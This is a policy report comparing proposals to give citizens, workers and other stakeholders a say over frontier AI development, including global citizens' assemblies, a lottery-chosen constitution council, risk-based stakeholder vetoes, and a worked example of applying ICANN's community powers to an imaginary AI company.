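Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, want ordinary people from around the world to help decide how fast AI develops. Their essay, *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), compares the race between AI companies, and between the United States and China, to a stag hunt. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they catch a stag and eat well, but if any of them leaves to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal, the stag escapes. The stag represents development slow enough to be safe, and the hare is the lead that a company or country gains by racing ahead.

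Suppose that a shared slowdown is worth 4 to each of two rivals, racing is worth 3 whatever the other does, and slowing down alone is worth 0. Slowing down is then the better choice only if a side is more than 75% sure that the other will do the same, because 75% of 4 is 3. If inspections raised that confidence from 50% to 90%, the expected value of slowing down would rise from 2 to 3.6, more than the 3 from racing, and both sides would slow down voluntarily. But a side that valued winning alone at 5 would race even if it were certain that the other would slow down.

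Landemore and Tang propose a citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of the labs and of national governments. They think that reassurance requires both verification and a witness every side believes, and that evaluators hired by the labs, who apply the labs' own risk thresholds, cannot reassure a rival government. The assembly's members could not inspect a training run themselves, so they would depend on evaluators who could. Washington and Beijing would also both have to believe that the members were chosen fairly.

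Citizens' assemblies normally choose members by lottery. Landemore and Tang published an earlier version of the plan with Andrew Sorota in Fortune (2023). In that version, the United Nations would commission the process and separate groups of stakeholders would design it. People who had served on earlier citizens' assemblies would help govern it, with a balance between richer and poorer countries.

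#### Starting with the chatbots

A global assembly would take years to organize. Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, published in August 2026, therefore suggests three stages:

1. The big AI companies use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should do and what it should never do. This could produce a draft set of principles within months.
2. People discuss the draft with each other online, with AI systems as facilitators, and correct it.
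3. Local and national citizens' assemblies, combined with referendums where possible, send their conclusions to a global assembly. It can approve, amend or replace the earlier drafts.

Landemore acknowledges that chatbot users are not a representative sample of humanity and that the models would not summarize users' answers neutrally. She cites an investigation by *The Economist* that found the values of 25 leading models were often more extreme than those of the average person in 88 countries. The first stage would also depend on the companies that the principles are supposed to guide. The later stages would correct some of these problems, but only if the companies and governments waited for them.

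The final document would not be legally binding. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which courts cannot enforce but governments and campaigners cite. She expects countries and companies that refuse to take part to lose credibility, a place in joint safety research and favorable access to chips. An assembly could not impose those losses itself. The US government, for example, would have to choose to withhold chips from a company that ignored the principles.

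Tang (2026), in *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock*, cites a precedent with more force, the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Tang argues that investors made companies change their refrigerants only after the treaty set an end date, and that AI likewise needs shared rules as well as voluntary promises. An assembly's recommendations would put similar pressure on companies only if governments made them law.

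#### Versions with more leverage

According to Democracy Without Borders, Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas also proposed that a citizens' assembly with members from all over the world replace OpenAI's appointed board members or join them. The assembly could decide for the company if it replaced them, but if it only joined them, its power would depend on its share of the votes.

In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, legal scholar Kevin Frazier (2026) proposes a council of 100 Americans chosen by lottery for two-year terms. The council would select three model constitutions, like the one Anthropic uses for Claude, from drafts by AI companies, research organizations and members of the public who collected 100,000 signatures. Only models trained on one of the three would qualify for federal contracts.

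A company could refuse and give up the contracts. If it earned $40 billion a year, including $1 billion from the federal government, it would lose 2.5% of its revenue. Frazier expects few companies to refuse, partly because private customers may prefer models that meet the same standard. His council would have no say over when a company released a model or how powerful the model was.

### Vetoes that depend on the risk

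*The Last Vote* (Sahoo and Chhawacharia, 2025) proposes government regulation involving seven groups: technical practitioners, academic researchers, elected representatives, civil society organizations, industry, affected communities and international partners. The groups would have more influence over riskier systems. They could comment on low-risk systems, and there would be citizen panels and workshops for medium-risk systems. For high-risk systems, the groups would share the decision and have vetoes and a right of appeal.

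An "Incident Severity Score" would combine the judgments of different groups to help determine the risk. This gives a group that wants a veto a reason to exaggerate the danger, and a company that wants to avoid one a reason to play it down. Sahoo and Chhawacharia concede that their way of combining judgments assumes rational behavior and may miss strategic manipulation.

The proposal would phase in the system over six years. The first two years would cover local pilot projects and the writing of rules on rights and appeals. In the next two, scoring would become compulsory for political advertising, synthetic news and chatbots aimed at voters, and safety committees with members from different groups could order changes or shut a system down. After that, the rules would extend to medium-risk systems, and local boards would oversee those with mainly local effects. Six years is a long time in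 AI development, and a general model with dangerous hacking skills would not obviously be among the first systems covered.

Seven vetoes would also make approval difficult. If each group independently approved 90% of high-risk systems and any one group could block a system, only about 48% would pass (0.9⁷). That might be the right result for very dangerous systems, but if the vetoes also covered restrictions, the industry group could block those alone.

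The proposal in *The Last Vote* would bind companies that never agreed to it, because its authority would come from law. But Sahoo and Chhawacharia admit that they have limited ways to enforce it against powerful companies and no clear method for identifying legitimate community representatives.

### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Who has a voice | How they get their seats | What they decide | What triggers the power | If the company refuses | Binding on the company? |
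|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stakeholder council (Collective Intelligence Project) | Experts and the public | Rotation, with the method left open | Contentious questions | A referral by the company | It outvotes one director or breaks a contract | Only with a binding contract or a golden share |
| Two-chamber firm (Ferreras) | Workers and investors | Each group chooses its own chamber | Major company decisions and top managers | Any such decision | The decision fails without both majorities | Yes, from inside |
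| Global assembly (Landemore and Tang) | People around the world | Normally a lottery | The pace of AI and principles for its use | A commission from the UN | It may lose credibility, research partners or chips | No, it acts from outside |
| Constitution council (Frazier) | The American public | Lottery | Which three model constitutions qualify | A two-year cycle, or a review when capabilities change | It loses federal contracts | Only if it wants those contracts |
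| *The Last Vote* (Sahoo and Chhawacharia) | Seven stakeholder groups | Method unclear | High-risk uses of AI | A high risk rating | Committees can order changes or a shutdown | Yes, by law from outside |

### Objections and replies

#### Ordinary people lack the expertise

Most members of the public cannot tell from a technical report whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. A council that misunderstood the evidence might block a harmless model or approve a dangerous one.

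One reply is to choose questions that suit the people answering them. Frazier's council would spend three months learning about AI and then choose among documents that others had written. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* recommends that an assembly agree on limits before an emergency, so that officials can act quickly within them, and that it review afterward whether institutions behaved legitimately. For example, an assembly might decide that no company may release a model that gives novices substantial help with a biological weapon, and experts would then test whether a particular model does.

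Experts would still have a lot of influence over the answer. Frazier wants experts from government and industry to compile the training materials, and those materials could favor industry's view of the risks. Facts and values are also hard to separate, because what counts as "substantial help" depends on how much risk people will accept. But company boards have the same problem. Ben Bernanke, an economist who helps choose Anthropic's directors, also has to rely on specialists to judge a model.

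#### Outsiders might leak secrets

A company's secrets include its models' weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. Test results can also be dangerous if they describe how to misuse a model. Each additional person with access to such secrets adds to the risk of a leak. If each person had an independent 0.5% chance of leaking something in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 5% with ten people and 63% with 200.

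The companies have already accepted some of this risk by promising independent evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) also calls for government testing on classified computers and for published safety reports with sensitive passages removed. An outside council could similarly have a few vetted delegates read the full evidence and give everyone else a summary.

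This works for the technical details, but it weakens representation. Users who cannot see the evidence have to trust their delegate, much as they now have to trust Anthropic's trustees, although they could at least choose the delegate.

#### Employees own shares

Anthropic went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and hundreds of its employees now have more than $100 million each, according to Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*. If delaying a model lowered the share price by 5%, an employee with $100 million in shares would lose $5 million. Schneider and his colleagues support more power for workers, but they warn that employees may not put the public first when so much money is at stake.

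Employees do not always follow their financial interests. By late September 2026, more than 1,300 people at leading AI companies had called on the US government to support an international slowdown. This is good evidence that many of them worry about the pace of development, but weaker evidence that they would vote to delay their own company's model. Delaying one company's release would cost its employees more than an international slowdown would, because competitors would not be held back and might take the company's customers.

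A company could limit the conflict by giving each worker one vote and barring anyone with a large shareholding from serving as a delegate. But the second rule would exclude many of the people who know the models best.

#### Outsiders would take too long

A months-long veto process could make a product obsolete before its release. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* suggests using several citizens' juries at once, each responsible for one subject, such as safety or economic change, with another jury to settle conflicts between them. Each jury could reconvene quickly when circumstances changed.

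Convening members quickly does not help them understand a new problem quickly, and those with jobs may not be free at short notice. Setting limits in advance works better for most releases, because a company can proceed without asking if it stays within them. For the remaining cases, much depends on whether a company may release its model when the reviewers are late. OpenAI's proposal for compulsory government testing would let a company do so without penalty if the testers missed their deadline. If companies had to wait instead, a short-staffed testing agency could delay every company's models indefinitely.

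#### Elected governments should decide

OpenAI argues that democratic governments should make the rules for AI and that no single lab, company or interest group should decide how fast AI develops. Unlike a council of stakeholders, these governments have a mandate from voters. They also have classified intelligence and the power to punish.

However, under OpenAI's own plan, the developer would make the final decision on whether to release a model. The government's testing center would evaluate the most capable models and recommend safeguards, and the developer would explain publicly how it had responded. Even if Congress adopted the whole plan, the plan would still leave room to give outsiders a veto inside the company.

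In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) doubts that the current government is acting democratically. The White House negotiated a voluntary agreement with AI companies in September 2026, while its consumer protection agency was investigating several of them. Austin contrasts this with polls in which 57% of Americans favored immediate federal regulation and 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed AI down.

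Those polls support better regulation more clearly than they support seats on company boards, since someone can want Congress to act without wanting a users' delegate at OpenAI. People who cannot vote in American elections have a stronger reason to want another way to influence AI companies. Landemore does not want to exclude governments. In an episode of Frazier's podcast *Scaling Laws*, she discussed why elected officials, experts and companies should not decide AI's purpose and limits on their own.

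### ICANN's design at an imaginary AI company

None of these proposals gives several constituencies joint powers like those of ICANN's Empowered Community. The example below, written for this report, applies ICANN's design to Northgate AI, an imaginary listed Delaware public benefit corporation with nine directors.

Northgate's stockholders elect four directors, including the chief executive. A nonprofit association, the Northgate Community, holds a special share that elects the other five. Each of its five constituencies has a council that nominates one of these directors:

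- Employees and long-term contractors elect their council, with one vote each.
- Individual users get theirs by lottery from the company's account holders.
- Business customers choose theirs through a trade association.
- Civil society organizations elect theirs from an approved list.
- A lottery in several countries selects a council for the general public.

The charter copies ICANN's thresholds. The Community can reject the release of a model above a set level of capability if four constituencies support the rejection and no more than one objects, the same threshold as for rejecting an ICANN budget. Changes to the protected parts of the charter need the support of seven of the nine directors and three constituencies, again with no more than one constituency objecting. A three-quarters vote of a constituency's council can remove the director that constituency nominated.

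#### A disputed model release

Northgate's tests show that a new model can break into weakly protected computer networks without help. The company believes its safeguards will stop most misuse. On 1 March 2027 the board approves the release by six votes to three, with a launch planned for 16 March. The civil society council petitions against the release, and the public council supports the petition.

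| Stage | Last day under ICANN's timetable | Last day under a two-week timetable |
|---|---|---|
| Petition | 22 March | 6 March |
| Second supporter | 29 March | 8 March |
| Forum | 19 April | 11 March |
| Vote | 10 May | 15 March |

ICANN's timetable is too slow for a product launch. If Northgate could launch during the process, people would have used the model for eight weeks before the vote, and an attacker might already have done serious damage. If the charter made the company wait, even a release that nobody opposed would slip to 22 March, because someone could still petition until then. A two-week process would be fast enough for the company, but only councils with paid members and standing authority to act could meet the deadlines, and they would not have time to consult millions of users.

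Suppose that Northgate uses the two-week timetable. The councils vote on 15 March:

| Constituency | Vote on rejecting the release |
|---|---|
| Civil society | Support |
| General public | Support |
| Individual users | Support |
| Employees | Abstain |
| Business customers | Object |

Three votes to reject the release are not enough, so the model launches the next day. If the employees had also voted to reject it, the release would have failed by four to one. The employees hold the deciding vote, but they also own shares that would probably fall in value after a rejection.

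If the charter instead required the Community to approve releases, as ICANN's community must approve changes to its most important bylaws, the model would not launch. With the same preferences, only the business customers would support the release, while three constituencies would oppose it and the employees would abstain. Whoever writes the charter therefore settles many future disputes by choosing between a right to reject and a right to approve.

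Northgate would also look for ways around a veto. It could describe the model as an update to an existing one, or use it only internally to write its own software. By contrast, ICANN's budget is a single document that the board has to adopt every year, so everyone knows what the constituencies are voting on. The definition of "release" must cover internal use and limited trials, or the veto will miss some of the riskiest decisions.

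#### A change to the charter

On 1 June 2027 Northgate's board votes seven to two to raise the capability level at which the Community can review a model, which would exempt most of the company's products from review. The charter requires the Community to hold a forum by 1 July and vote by 22 July. Employees and business customers support the change, civil society and the general public object, and individual users abstain. With two groups for and two against, the change fails, and it would fail even if holders of 90% of the stock wanted it.

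This part of ICANN's design works well at a company if the charter also protects the special share in a merger. But stockholders also limit what the constituencies can do. ICANN's board and its Empowered Community can change the most important rules together, because nobody else has a vote. If Northgate's board and all five constituencies wanted to review more models, they would still need the stockholders to approve a charter amendment.

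#### Removing a director

The director whom the users nominated voted for both the release and the charter change. On 1 September 2027, several users ask their council to remove the director. The charter allows three weeks each for accepting the petition, holding a forum and voting, so the vote takes place by 3 November. Of the council's 40 members, 29 vote for removal, one short of the required three-quarters, so the director stays. The other four constituencies have no say in the removal, even if they all want the director to leave.

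The power to recall a whole board is harder to copy. ICANN's constituencies can dismiss every director except the president, but Northgate's can dismiss only the five they appointed. Under Delaware law, a board of nine normally needs five directors for a quorum, so the remaining four could not make a valid decision. If the bylaws lowered the quorum to three, as Delaware allows, those four could make decisions but would run the company for the stockholders until new directors arrived. To avoid both problems, Northgate would need substitutes who could take office on the day of the recall.

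#### What ICANN has that an AI company lacks

ICANN had no stockholders to persuade in 2016, and its board had a strong reason to accept the new arrangement because the US government would not give up its contract until it was satisfied with ICANN's accountability. At a company, stockholders would have to approve a charter that gave outsiders five of nine board seats, and investors might pay less for the company's shares. Founders who control most of the votes could adopt such a charter more easily, but they would give up their own power. At other companies, the pressure to adopt one would have to come from a law, a government contract or a large customer.

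Most of ICANN's work can take place in public, but Northgate could not hold an open forum on how its model breaks into networks. News of a delayed release could also move the share price. Delegates who knew early would have to avoid trading and keep the news confidential, so they could not ask the people they represent what to do. They could consult the public on general limits beforehand, but would have to apply those limits to a particular model in private.

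Another difficulty would be organizing the constituencies. The address registries, country domain managers and domain businesses at ICANN already had organizations, staff and years of experience before they received legal powers in 2016. Chatbot users have nothing comparable. New America's *Working People Need Standing to Shape the AI Economy* (2026) similarly argues that worker and community groups need organizers and money to take part where the key decisions happen.

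An election is unlikely to create an organized user constituency on its own. Facebook, now Meta, once let its users vote on policy changes, and Frazier attributes the experiment's failure to low turnout. In December 2012 about 669,000 people voted and 88% opposed the company's changes, but the result would have bound Facebook only if 30% of its roughly one billion users had voted. Northgate's lottery avoids the turnout problem, but it draws from a list of accounts that the company holds, so an independent auditor would have to remove duplicate and automated accounts and check that the company had not left anyone out.

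Northgate also has competitors, while ICANN has none in running the root zone. If Northgate's constituencies blocked a dangerous model, customers could quickly buy a similar one from another company. The veto would keep Northgate from adding to the danger, but Northgate's stockholders would bear the cost and the public would get only part of the benefit. The constituencies would achieve more if they held the same powers at every leading company, or if a regulator applied their limits to all of those companies.
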